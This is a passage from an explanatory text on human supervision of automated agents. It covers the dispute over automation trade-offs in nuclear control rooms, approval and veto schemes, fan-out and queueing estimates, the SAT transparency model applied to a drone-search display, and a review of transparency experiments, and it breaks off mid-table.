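In one study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts searched the data for moments when a crew had dropped out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from these cases that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another study, they tried to work out from the plant's records how automated each of six scenarios had been. They could get almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. This makes it hard to apply the ten-step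 scale to a whole plant, where dozens of automatic devices start and stop during a single task.

The remaining two studies varied how much a computer did in working through an operating procedure, essentially a long checklist. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures, which fits only half of the lumberjack effect. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the computer.

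The dispute centres on the second experiment, in which eight crews of licensed operators each worked with a manual procedure and with three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve stuck open. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and the crews' handling of the fault did not change. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

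Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested their claim. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when automated help disappears or is wrong, but in the study the valve failed while the procedure computer kept working. A computer that helps crews manage faults should be useful when a fault occurs. The study also did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during the fault.

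Wickens and colleagues also questioned the study's measurements. The awareness questionnaire asked crews, after each scenario, which plant readings had been important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a real difference in how they handled the fault. And the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves listed that result as support for the model, but Wickens and colleagues thought they gave it too little weight.

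Endsley accepted most of this criticism in a 2024 commentary, but not the point about the valve. She argued that a fault in the equipment beneath the automation is typical of how real trouble starts. She added that the crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it can hardly have surprised them after the first. They also had no competing tasks, and awareness seems to decline most when people have something else to attend to.

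Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall*. In a later reply to 15 commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that no awareness measure has been well validated for process control, so the complaint about their questionnaire would apply to any study in the field. They also noted that none of the commentators had defended the way most experiments stage a failure, in which the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason.

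The earlier studies with realistic tasks don't settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning count several as showing no trade-off, but one of these had only six participants and another had only three per condition. In a larger one, by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 experienced air traffic controllers looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. They did better with an automated aid while it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). Results from rail signalling are more encouraging. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload fell as automation rose, in both normal running and disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. They added that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

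Wickens and his colleagues are right that the nuclear study cannot show that experts cope well when the automation itself fails. Their own model may still be wrong for control rooms, and they concede that it remains open whether the effect carries over to complex real work. Endsley points to a review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58 percent of which she classes as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that the problem affects experienced crews, but not how often, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which the pilots caught the fault. A designer should treat the trade-off as a serious risk and test for it with the intended operators, rather than rely on a scale of automation to predict its size.

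### Approve, veto or report

In practice, many of the choices are between levels 5, 6 and 7 of the scale. At level 5 the agent asks first, at level 6 it acts unless someone stops it, and at level 7 it acts and then reports.

| Scheme | If the operator does nothing | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on approval | Nothing happens | The operator can stop a mistake before it does harm | The agent waits, and the operator may approve without thinking |
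| Acts unless vetoed | The agent goes ahead | Work continues while the operator is busy | An operator who has not noticed seems to agree |
| Acts and reports | The agent has already acted | Suits actions that cannot wait | The operator can only repair the damage |

Approval gives weaker protection than it appears to, even though it is the obvious choice for an action that is dangerous and hard to undo. By the time the agent asks for approval, it has analysed the situation and selected an action, and the operator only has to press a button. If Onnasch and her colleagues are right about why selecting an action matters, pressing the button will do little to maintain the operator's understanding. Automation bias can also lead the operator to approve a wrong recommendation.

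Alternatively, the agent can lay out a few options and let the operator choose. The operator still decides, but this takes longer and may not improve the decision. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people and a computer generating options together did worse than either did alone.

A veto works only if the time limit is long enough for the operator to notice the message, understand it and decide, perhaps while dealing with something else. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone watching one robot but too short for someone watching eight. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell compared schemes of this kind in 2007 with people supervising several simulated drones. According to Endsley, performance was worse when the automation went ahead unless the operator objected, particularly when plans had to change often. The experiment had only three people per condition, and the difference fell just short of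 statistical significance (p = 0.07). Jamieson and Skraaning count the same result as no effect.

Acting first and reporting afterwards makes sense when delay is more dangerous than a mistake, or when the operator can easily reverse the action. A drone with a nearly empty battery should not wait for permission to fly home. But reports pile up, and if the agent sends fifty an hour and all but one are routine, the operator will probably stop reading them carefully. Levels 8 and 9 avoid this overload. However, at level 8 the agent reports only when asked, and an operator who doesn't know that something has happened won't ask about it, while at level 9 the agent decides what to tell her.

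The same agent can use all three schemes. A search drone might return without asking when its battery is low, change its search pattern unless the operator vetoes the change, and request approval before entering airspace where a helicopter is flying. The operator has to remember which rule applies to which action, so there should be few rules, and they should not change without notice.

### Automation that changes during the work

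A fixed division of work between operator and agent will sometimes be wrong. The share that suits the operator in a quiet hour may be too much for her in an emergency, or too little to keep her attentive on a long night shift. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, blames many of automation's unexpected drawbacks on designers who set its type and level permanently. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, treats when to automate as a separate design choice from what to automate and how much.

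In adaptable automation, the operator chooses when to change the level of automation, while in adaptive automation the machine changes it based on events, the operator's performance or an estimate of her workload. Some systems estimate workload from heart rate or brain activity.

Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, point out that adaptable automation gives the operator one more thing to manage, and that she is least able to manage it when she most needs help. Adaptive automation spares her that work but lets the machine decide who does what. They favour a mixture in which the operator normally chooses the level of automation and the machine steps in under special conditions, such as a hard time limit.

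Adaptive automation can also cause mode confusion, since the operator may not notice that the machine has handed back a task. If the machine takes over a task because she is overloaded, it reduces her workload but also makes her less aware of part of the situation just as the situation gets difficult. Its estimate of her workload can also be wrong, since her heart may be racing from climbing stairs rather than from struggling with the work.

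Shifting work to the machine does not always lighten the operator's load either. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm performance if it merely makes the operator's work more diffuse. A person who no longer has to steer but must watch for six kinds of steering failure may be no less busy. Switching between levels of automation, in either direction, therefore needs to be designed as carefully as the levels themselves.

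Besides changing the level of automation to manage workload, a designer can return a task to the operator for a while to keep her involved. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using the same kind of simulated flight as in the gauge experiment on complacency. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at spotting the automation's failures. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before.

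The results were similar whether everyone got a manual period or only those who had been monitoring badly. This helps designers, because a timetable is much easier to build than a system that judges people's attention. But the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it does not show how often an operator would need a manual period over months of work. Manual periods also add workload and the risk of human error, so they belong in calm conditions, when the operator has time to hand the task back if something goes wrong.

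### How many agents one person can supervise

The usual estimate starts from two averages. Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention. The number of agents one person can handle is called the fan-out, and Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave a simple formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

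fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can travel for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 30 seconds. While the first robot is travelling, the operator has time to help 120 / 30 = 4 others. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of 5. The operator helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Real operators will rarely reach this limit. At five robots, the operator is busy every second, with no time to look at the wider situation or to rest. The formula also relies on the robots needing help one at a time. If two of them reach difficult crossings at the same moment, one has to wait, and the operator cannot make up for the delay by helping a robot before it has a problem.

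Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an idea of the cost. Hussein and Abbass describe a model of this type, by Donmez and colleagues, in which the operator is a single server working through a queue of tasks. Keep the averages of 120 and 30 seconds, but let each robot need help at random, let the length of the interventions vary randomly too, and have the operator help the robots in the order they ask. The standard formulas then give these results:

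| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots travelling at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 54 seconds | 3.5 |

If five robots took perfect turns needing the operator, none would ever wait and four would be travelling at any moment. When their requests come at random times, about two in three have to wait, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Adding a sixth robot raises the average number travelling by only about a third of a robot and makes all the others wait longer.

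Whether this matters depends on what a robot does while it waits. A robot that stops safely on the pavement loses some time, but 37 seconds may be far too long for a drone flying toward a hillside, and since that figure is an average, the longest waits could be much longer. A designer should start from the longest wait that is safe for an agent and reduce the number of agents until longer waits are rare enough.

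Assuming random timing is still fairly optimistic, because it treats each robot's problems as independent. A snow shower or a lost radio link can affect all the robots within a minute. Fan-out calculated under normal conditions is no guide to how many robots one person can handle at such times, when the operator matters most.

The operator also needs time to work out what is going on. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell extended the fan-out formula to include the time robots wait in the queue and the time they wait because the operator has lost situation awareness. If the operator in the example needs 15 seconds to understand the situation each time she turns to a new robot, each intervention takes 45 seconds, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 120 / 45 + 1, or about 3.7. She could then supervise three robots, or perhaps fewer if the timing is irregular. Hussein and Abbass report that frequent switching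 between tasks also makes people slower and more prone to error, so the interaction time may grow as the designer adds agents.

An agent that asks for approval at every step has a short neglect time, so one person can supervise only a few such agents. Increasing the automation, so that the agent acts and then reports, lengthens the neglect time and raises the calculated fan-out. But an operator who has not looked at an agent for an hour may need much longer to understand its problem, and a fan-out calculated from the old interaction time will then be too high.

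A more promising way to raise the number of agents one person can supervise is to change what the operator commands. Endsley distinguishes controlling an agent by hand from calling up a prepared routine or giving the agent a goal. One instruction to search the north side of a valley can replace a dozen route changes, so the interaction is shorter and the operator still chooses where to search. In a simulated foraging task that Hussein and Abbass cite, autonomous swarms of simple robots outperformed swarms whose low-level actions people controlled. People were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings, which is a reason to have them set goals while the robots steer themselves.

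## Designing what the agent shows

After dividing the work, the designer has to decide how the operator will learn the items on her list as she works. Most advice on this uses the term "transparency", which has at least two meanings that can lead to conflicting design choices.

### Seeing through and seeing into

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) found that research on robots uses "transparent" in two senses. A system can be transparent because people do not notice it, like a clean window, or because they can see how it works, like a watch with a glass back. The paper compares transparency to what Marvin Minsky called a "suitcase word", one with several meanings packed into it.

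In teleoperation, a person controls a distant robot by hand, and engineers try to make the equipment between them transparent. The operator moves a handle, the robot's arm copies the movement, and the handle pushes back with the forces the arm meets. In a perfectly transparent system, the arm follows her hand exactly and she perceives the remote place as if she were there, without feeling the equipment. Delays in the communication link reduce this transparency.

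When researchers call an autonomous agent transparent, they usually mean that the operator can understand what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. This meaning can be called "seeing into" the agent, as opposed to "seeing through" it, though neither is an established term.

Seeing through an interface supports global awareness. A sharp camera picture with no delay helps the operator notice loose rock in front of a robot, but she cannot tell from it whether the robot has detected the rock. Seeing into the agent supports local awareness. A panel with the robot's plan and reasons shows her that it is about to turn left, but she may not know that someone is standing to its left, just outside the range of its sensors.

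A designer cannot simply maximise both kinds of transparency. Suppose a remote arm stops pressing when it reaches a set force. If the operator cannot feel the equipment at all, she cannot tell whether the arm has hit something solid or reached its own limit. She needs some sign of what the machine is contributing, even if that makes the connection less realistic. On a screen, the two kinds also compete for space and her attention.

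Some displays show both the environment and what the agent has detected in it. For example, a car can show a camera picture of the road with an outline around everything it has detected. If a pedestrian has no outline, the driver can tell that the car hasn't detected them. The tablet in the Tempe car had no such display.

### The SAT model

The SAT model, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014, describes what an agent should show so that people can understand it. It sorts this information into three levels, illustrated here with a robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers.

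| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, plans and proposed actions | The robot is going round the hill to the meeting point |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account | The direct route crosses rough ground, where the robot could overheat |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are | It should arrive ten minutes late, and may use more of its battery than planned |

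The levels follow Endsley's scheme of perceiving, understanding and projecting. Chen and colleagues combined it with two accounts of what there is to know about an agent.

The first is the belief-desire-intention account, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described in 1995. It treats a software agent as having beliefs (the information it acts on), desires (the states it is meant to bring about) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). For example, a search drone might believe that a wood is unsearched, desire to find the missing walker, and intend to fly along the wood's northern edge. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) places desires and intentions at SAT level 1 and beliefs at level 2, alongside the agent's reasoning.

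The second account comes from research on trust. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See identified three factors on which an operator's trust in automation depends:

- **Purpose** is what the designers meant the machine to do, and whether people are using it for that.
- **Process** is how the machine works, and whether its method suits the task.
- **Performance** is how reliable, predictable and capable it is.

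Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle that looks for threats along a route (purpose). The operator should understand whether its program only monitors an area or can identify threats within a certain distance (process). She should also know that it tends to be unreliable on some terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer (performance).

In 2012, Lee proposed that an interface should show all three factors and their history, simply enough not to overload the operator. The history can change what a reading means. A drone that has just lost its radio link for the third time in an hour needs closer attention than one that has lost it once, even though their current status is the same.

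The boundaries between the SAT levels are loose. For instance, Chen and colleagues list past performance under both level 2 and level 3. This overlap matters little if the designer uses the levels to check for gaps. Confusing the SAT levels with Endsley's matters more, because Endsley's describe what the operator knows rather than what the display contains. For example, an agent's next planned step is level 1 information in the SAT model, but an operator uses it to project what will happen, which is Endsley's level 3.

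The SAT model also differs from Endsley's in that its levels need not build on one another. According to Chen and colleagues, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its expected result (level 3). A driver can act on "take the next exit and arrive ten minutes sooner" without hearing about the accident ahead. This is plausible, but the experiments that Cha and colleagues describe from two of the laboratory's projects did not test it, because they added the levels in order and no display showed only levels 1 and 3.

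Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce calibrated trust, which matches what the agent can do, rather than simply more trust. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the agent's correct suggestions and overrides its wrong ones. If a display shows that the agent is unreliable, the operator should trust the agent less. A designer who judges displays by how much operators say they trust the agent may therefore choose one that hides the agent's faults.

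An agent that reports its uncertainty can still gain trust. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) suggests that operators come to trust a less reliable agent's ability to recognise its own limits. They may then rely on it more overall while rejecting more of its doubtful suggestions.

### Transparency in both directions

In the 2014 SAT model, information flows only from the agent to the operator. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory had proposed a broader model a year earlier. Alonso and de la Puente describe its two halves as robot-to-human transparency, which covers what the robot conveys about itself, and robot-of-human transparency, which covers what the robot knows about the person. Lyons also included which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the robot, and which need both. In a later paper, Lyons and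 Havig described the aim as shared awareness and shared intent.

Operators need to see what the agent has concluded about them, because it may act on a mistaken conclusion. Cha and colleagues describe a simulated supply robot that sometimes misinterprets the soldiers it accompanies. When they get down to crawl under an obstacle, it responds as if they were taking cover from gunfire. If its display reads "squad taking cover", the soldiers can see the mistake behind its strange behavior.

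*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes a program that estimates a fighter pilot's workload, fatigue and other states from physiological readings and behavior, and forecasts how they will change. Each estimate would include its confidence, the period it covers and the conditions that would make it invalid. The program could report that its sensor data were too poor to use, but it should not declare a pilot unfit because of an uncertain pattern. This is still a proposal, and Midwood calls for tests in simulators and realistic operations.

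Jessie Chen and her co-authors extended the SAT model in a similar direction in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. In their version, the operator and the agent tell each other their goals, reasoning and projections, and their parts in any shared task. The operator can intervene at every level by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting a prediction.

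The extended model also describes how the levels affect each other inside the agent. In its example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Once the vehicle has chosen to go to the tree first, only the obstacles on that route matter, and its predictions change accordingly. When it later gets stuck in a mud puddle on the way to the sign, its situation no longer matches its prediction, so it adopts a new goal of getting out, which changes its reasoning and predictions again. The designer should therefore update all three parts of the display together, because a new route shown with the old arrival time could mislead the operator more than a route with no arrival time.

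The two models emphasise different ways for an agent to learn about the person. Lyons's robot-of-human transparency includes monitoring her, while the SAT extension relies more on her telling the agent what it needs to know. Monitoring takes none of her time, but the agent may draw the wrong conclusion. The agent is more likely to get the right information if she provides it, but she has to stop to do so.

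A good control can make it quicker to tell an agent what to prioritize. Cha and colleagues describe one by Shaikh and Goodrich for planning a robot's route. The operator mixes red for "quickly", green for "stealthily" and blue for "safely", and the mixture sets the robot's priorities and displays them. People in a small comparison found this version the most appealing and the easiest to use, although that does not show that they chose better routes with it.

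### From the list to the screen

Applying the SAT model starts with the local items from the goal-directed task analysis. Here are the items for the search with four drones, each with its SAT level and a suitable form.

| Local item | SAT level | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's position, battery, radio link and faults | 1 | Symbols on the map |
| The planner's current plan | 1 | Lines on the map |
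| The reasons for the plan | 2 | Short text |
| Relevant facts the planner does not have | 2 | List of the sources it uses, with their age |
| What the planner and drones will do next | 1 for planned steps, 3 for expected results | Lines on the map, with times |
| What will happen if the operator intervenes or a radio link drops | 3 | Preview on the map |
| What the drones and planner do badly in the present conditions | 3 | Outlined areas on the map |
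| Who controls each drone, and what the planner decides without asking | In the 2018 extension only | Symbol beside each drone |

Two of these items need extra care. The planner cannot report a police message it never received, but it can list the sources it uses. An operator who sees that police messages are not among them knows that she has to pass on the farmer's sighting herself. The last item, who is in charge, has no obvious place in the original SAT model, so a designer who worked only from the model's three levels could easily leave it out.

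If time or money is short, the designer should get level 1 right first. Alonso and de la Puente cite earlier research in which many failures of situation awareness began when operators did not receive information clearly.

#### Text, symbols and maps

Anything with a location usually belongs on the map. One prototype that Chen and colleagues describe draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it. In another design, a large red X marks where a vehicle lost contact, and lines show where it was going, where its program will now take it, and where it will go if contact returns. The operator doesn't have to remember what the vehicle does when it loses contact.

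Maps can also show what a drone cannot do. In a design by Fuchs and colleagues, which Cha and colleagues reproduce, dark shading marks the ground a drone has covered and light shading marks the ground it has yet to cover. Ground that it cannot cover on its remaining battery has no shading. A yellow line marks the part of the route from which the drone could reach its next waypoint but not get home. The operator can see the consequence of a low battery without having to work it out from a percentage.

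Symbols let an operator compare several agents at a glance. Kilgore and Voshell suggested enlarging the icons of vehicles that can reach a target sooner and fading those without the right equipment. The operator can then see why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

Each visual code should have only one meaning. In examples from the US Army's laboratory, a larger icon can mean an earlier arrival, a better fit with the plan or a faster vehicle. A faded icon can mean either unsuitable equipment or uncertain information. Each of these codes can work alone, but an operator who uses displays with different codes may mistake an uncertain report for an unsuitable drone.

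A single symbol can also carry too much information. Ewart de Visser and colleagues designed an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues point out that operators would have to learn many combinations, and that icons with different meanings could look almost identical.

An agent usually needs words to explain its reasons. The explanation should include why it rejected the obvious alternative, because this choice often puzzles the operator. The US defence research agency DARPA put this question first among those it wanted AI systems to answer: "Why did the system do that and not something else?"

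A robot can convey some information without a screen. Roboticists have developed legible motion, in which a robot moves so that people can tell early what it is going to do. Lights can help too. The factory worker who thought a robot had broken down when it stopped to plan might have waited if a lamp had signalled "planning".

#### Showing uncertainty

People often misjudge probabilities. An increase in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges instead of single numbers, and say that people find pictures easier to compare than numbers. They also say that research has not clearly established which method is best.

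In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people decided whether an icon stood for a friend or an enemy. The display degraded the icon more when the classification was less certain. According to Cha and colleagues, people did better with the degraded icon alone than with a probability added.

A blurred icon shows how much doubt there is but not why, and the operator can often do more with the reason. If the display says "Forecast is two hours old," she can get a new one, whereas "60 percent confident" doesn't suggest any action. Cha and colleagues report that marking an outcome as uncertain helped even without a number, especially if the display could give a cause, such as the unknown condition of a road. Uncertainty information has not helped in every experiment, however, so a display should include it only where it helps.

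Chen and colleagues also advise military designers to show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. People faced with a likely loss tend to gamble to avoid it, and they process information about losses less well. But either wording influences the decision. In a search, "80 percent covered" may lead the operator to forget the unsearched fifth of the ground, where the walker could still be. The search map should show that area.

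#### Keeping it in the main display

The agent's information should appear where the operator is already looking. If she has to open one menu for drone 1's battery level and another for drone 3's, she must remember the first figure while she finds the second. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues recommend placing information that people have to combine close together, or linking it with colour or lines.

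The army laboratory had this problem with a planning agent that suggested two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. Students using the first version of the display hardly looked at its map. For the next experiment, the designers added information to the map, put the two plans on the same scales so people could compare them directly, and placed the explanation of any uncertainty level with its symbol.

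### When to explain

Even a well-arranged display can hold more than the operator has time to read. Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation, argues that nobody can follow everything an agent perceives, does and considers, and that if the operator had to try, the agent would save her very little work. He proposes moving much of the explanation to training and planning before the mission and to debriefing afterwards.

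| Time | What to explain | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How the agent works and where it fails | "Covered" means only that a drone has flown over the ground |
| Planning | Goals, priorities and rules for this mission | Every drone must come home with at least five minutes of battery |
| Action | Changes, and anything the operator would not expect | Drone 1 is leaving the ridge |
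| Debriefing | The full reasoning, including rejected options | Why the planner did not use drone 3 |

Preparation allows shorter messages. Chen and colleagues describe Playbook, a system by Miller and others that stores templates, called "plays", for common manoeuvres. The operator can adjust a play and start it with a brief command. If she has practised it, she knows from its name roughly what each vehicle will do, so the display needs to show only what is different this time.

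Debriefing depends on a record of what the agent did and why. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots keep such a record in an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigators after an accident. The same kind of record could help an operator understand a route change that puzzled her during the search.

A designer can move only some of the information from the agent's display to training, briefings and debriefings. Operators forget what they learned in training, no briefing covers a situation nobody foresaw, and a debriefing improves only later missions. The agent therefore has to show operators any fact they need during a mission to decide whether to intervene.

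How much an agent can show depends on the pace of the work. People had two minutes to compare two plans from the army laboratory's planning agent, so its display included explanations and ratings. The supply robot's display was for soldiers who could come under attack at any time, so it used a few icons to show the current plan, the main reason for it and the expected result. Midwood suggests that a recommendation, the reason for it, the system's confidence and the next action may be more useful to a pilot in combat than a full explanation.

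The pace can also change during a mission. Scali and Macredie suggest in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that the agent should switch to a simpler picture when the pace increases. They imagine a software navigator that tells a human pilot the exact position and order of every point to visit. When new points arrive too quickly for the pilot to keep up, the navigator shows only where the points are densest and the exact position of the next one.

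This idea was untested when Scali and Macredie proposed it. A display that changes its meaning when the operator is busiest could cause the same confusion as an unnoticed change of mode. They recommend that pilots practise with both pictures beforehand and that the navigator announce each switch.

### A display for one route change

Suppose the operator in the drone search has just told the planner about the farmer's sighting. Her screen has a map on the left and pictures from the four thermal cameras on the right. Drone 1 is searching a ridge. It has 27 minutes of battery left and is 6 minutes from the quarry, which will take 10 minutes to search. The flight home from the quarry takes 4 minutes. Drone 3 is a minute closer but doesn't have enough battery to search the quarry and fly home with its five-minute reserve intact.

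At 16:09, the planner announces that it will send drone 1 to the quarry in one minute unless the operator objects. A designer who wanted to show everything might produce the following messages.

| Part | Message | Environment information it crowds out |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: plan | "Drone 1: leaving ridge for quarry. Arrives 16:16." A dashed line marks the route. | Footpaths under the line, which the walker may have taken |
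| Level 2: reasons | "Why: farmer saw walker heading there at 15:50. Drone 3 is nearer but too low on battery." | Ground teams' positions, behind the text box |
| Level 3: expected result | "Expected: quarry searched by 16:26. Drone 1 home at 16:30 with 6 minutes' battery. Upper ridge left unsearched." Shading marks the ridge. | Tree cover on the ridge, under the shading |
| Level 3: uncertainty | "Fog may close the ridge from 16:40. Forecast is two hours old." | Part of drone 2's camera picture |
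| Authority | "Starts at 16:10 unless you stop it." A clock counts down. | Whatever the cameras pick up while she checks the clock |

Each message is short, but together they come to 62 words. At 200 words a minute, they take about 19 seconds to read, nearly a third of the time available for the operator to object. While she reads, a drone flying at 8 metres a second covers about 150 metres, and she isn't watching the pictures from any of the four drones. Moving the text to the edge of the screen would uncover the map, but the text would take just as long to read.

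Most of the text can go. The operator supplied the sighting herself, so she knows why the quarry matters. Drone 3's icon can show that its battery is low. Drone 1 will get home with a minute more than its reserve, so its return needs no comment unless something changes. What she might miss is the cost of the new route, because drone 1 may not get another chance to search the upper ridge before the fog arrives. A shorter version keeps that warning:

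"Drone 1 to quarry at 16:10 unless stopped. Upper ridge unsearched; fog there by about 16:40 (old forecast)."

This takes about five seconds to read. It contains SAT levels 1 and 3 and shows who decides. The reasons are one click away. It fits in a strip between the map and the camera pictures without covering either. The dashed route stays on the map, and an outline replaces the shading on the ridge so the trees stay visible.

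The message would have to include the reason if the operator did not already know it. Suppose the planner had moved drone 1 because it received a signal from a helicopter approaching the ridge. "Helicopter near ridge" should come first in the message, since it explains the route change and alerts her to a hazard to the other drones.

The operator also needs a quick way to reply. Suppose a ground team radios at 16:09 that fog is already covering the ridge. The operator moves the edge of the fog on the map, and the planner recalculates. Drone 1 can no longer search the ridge, so there is little reason to keep it there. The old warning about 16:40 must disappear as soon as she makes the correction, or she may stop the drone to save a search that is no longer possible.

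## What experiments show about transparency

A display can teach an operator a lot about an agent without helping her catch its mistakes. An operator who catches mistakes in the agent's suggestions may still cope badly when it breaks down. Most experimenters have measured only some of these outcomes, so any result in favour of transparency may apply only to those.

### Seventeen studies side by side

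*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments on whether transparency helps in safety-critical work. It looked for peer-reviewed studies, published between 2000 and the start of January 2021, that compared more and less transparent automation and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified, the oldest from 2014. About half of the 17 concerned military work, mainly drones and robots that support ground troops.

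Only nine of the 17 measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with transparency and others found no change, but none found that it fell. The results depended partly on what people had to do:

| Task | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with conflicting results | No change | Mostly better choices; decisions sometimes faster, sometimes slower |
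| Supervise the agent and step in when necessary | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
| Only watch the agent | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

This pattern is plausible, because someone who has to accept or reject a proposal can use the agent's reasons immediately, while someone who is only watching has no use for them. But the monitoring studies may also have produced weak results because their participants had nothing to do, which left little performance to measure.

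The conflicting result in the first row comes from one study, in which people planned missions for a helicopter working with drones. They answered questions about the situation more accurately when they had the agent's reasons, projections and uncertainties, but their ratings of their own awareness on a questionnaire did not differ. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This matters for several of the other studies, which relied on ratings alone.

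The evidence from the 17 studies is also limited. In 12 of them the participants were not experts, and most were students or local people who received money or course credit. The reviewers count four studies with experts, but two of these used ordinary car drivers, which leaves one with nuclear operators and one with airline pilots. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Because many papers reported few statistics, the reviewers could not calculate an average effect and had to compare which studies found improvements. This comparison can't show how large the benefit is or distinguish a small study that missed a real effect from a large one that found none.

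### Choosing between an agent's plans

The best evidence for transparency comes from tasks in which an agent proposes something and a person decides. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people defended a military base with unmanned land, sea and air vehicles that differed in speed, coverage and capability. A planning agent proposed several plans for using the vehicles, and participants had to choose the best one. Depending on the condition, they saw the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the agent's reasoning, projections and uncertainty.

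When people had more of this information, they accepted more of the agent's correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. They did not take longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor their eye movements showed extra workload.

Some of the agent's proposals were wrong, so the result from Mercado and colleagues shows that people caught more of its errors. It does not show that they knew more about either the base or the agent, because the researchers did not measure situation awareness. The setting also favoured catching errors, since the participants knew that a decision was due, had the proposals in front of them, and had no reason to assume that the agent was right.

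Stowers and colleagues (2020) used a similar task and also found that people made better choices with a more transparent agent, but took longer to make them. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had people compare two plans for sending a vehicle to search an area, checking each for travel time, search time and fuel. People made more accurate decisions when the agent was more transparent.

A result from airline pilots is harder to interpret. Sadler and colleagues (2016) asked pilots to act as ground staff and find alternative landing sites for aircraft that could not use their planned destination. A program recommended diversions, and the pilots had to check them. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the pilots verified the recommendations less when the program was more transparent. They may have saved time by skipping checks because the display already contained what they needed, or they may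 have become complacent because the explanation sounded competent. To find out which, an experimenter would have to see whether the pilots who checked less also let more bad diversions through.

### Watching a robot that needs no help

The monitoring studies include several on the US Army's Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply robot that accompanies a group of soldiers. An early one, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), is not among the 17 because the reviewers left out technical reports. It divided 45 students into three groups of 15, and all of them watched an icon of the robot travel along a fixed route on a map.

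The first group saw the current status of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each in green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map that marked conditions such as rough ground or enemy jamming of radio signals. The third group saw all of this plus the robot's predicted status at the end of the route, with uncertain zones in fainter colours.

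During six short scenarios, the experimenters repeatedly asked the students eight questions. These are the average scores on six of them:

| Question | Status only | Zones added | Projections and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
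| What hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

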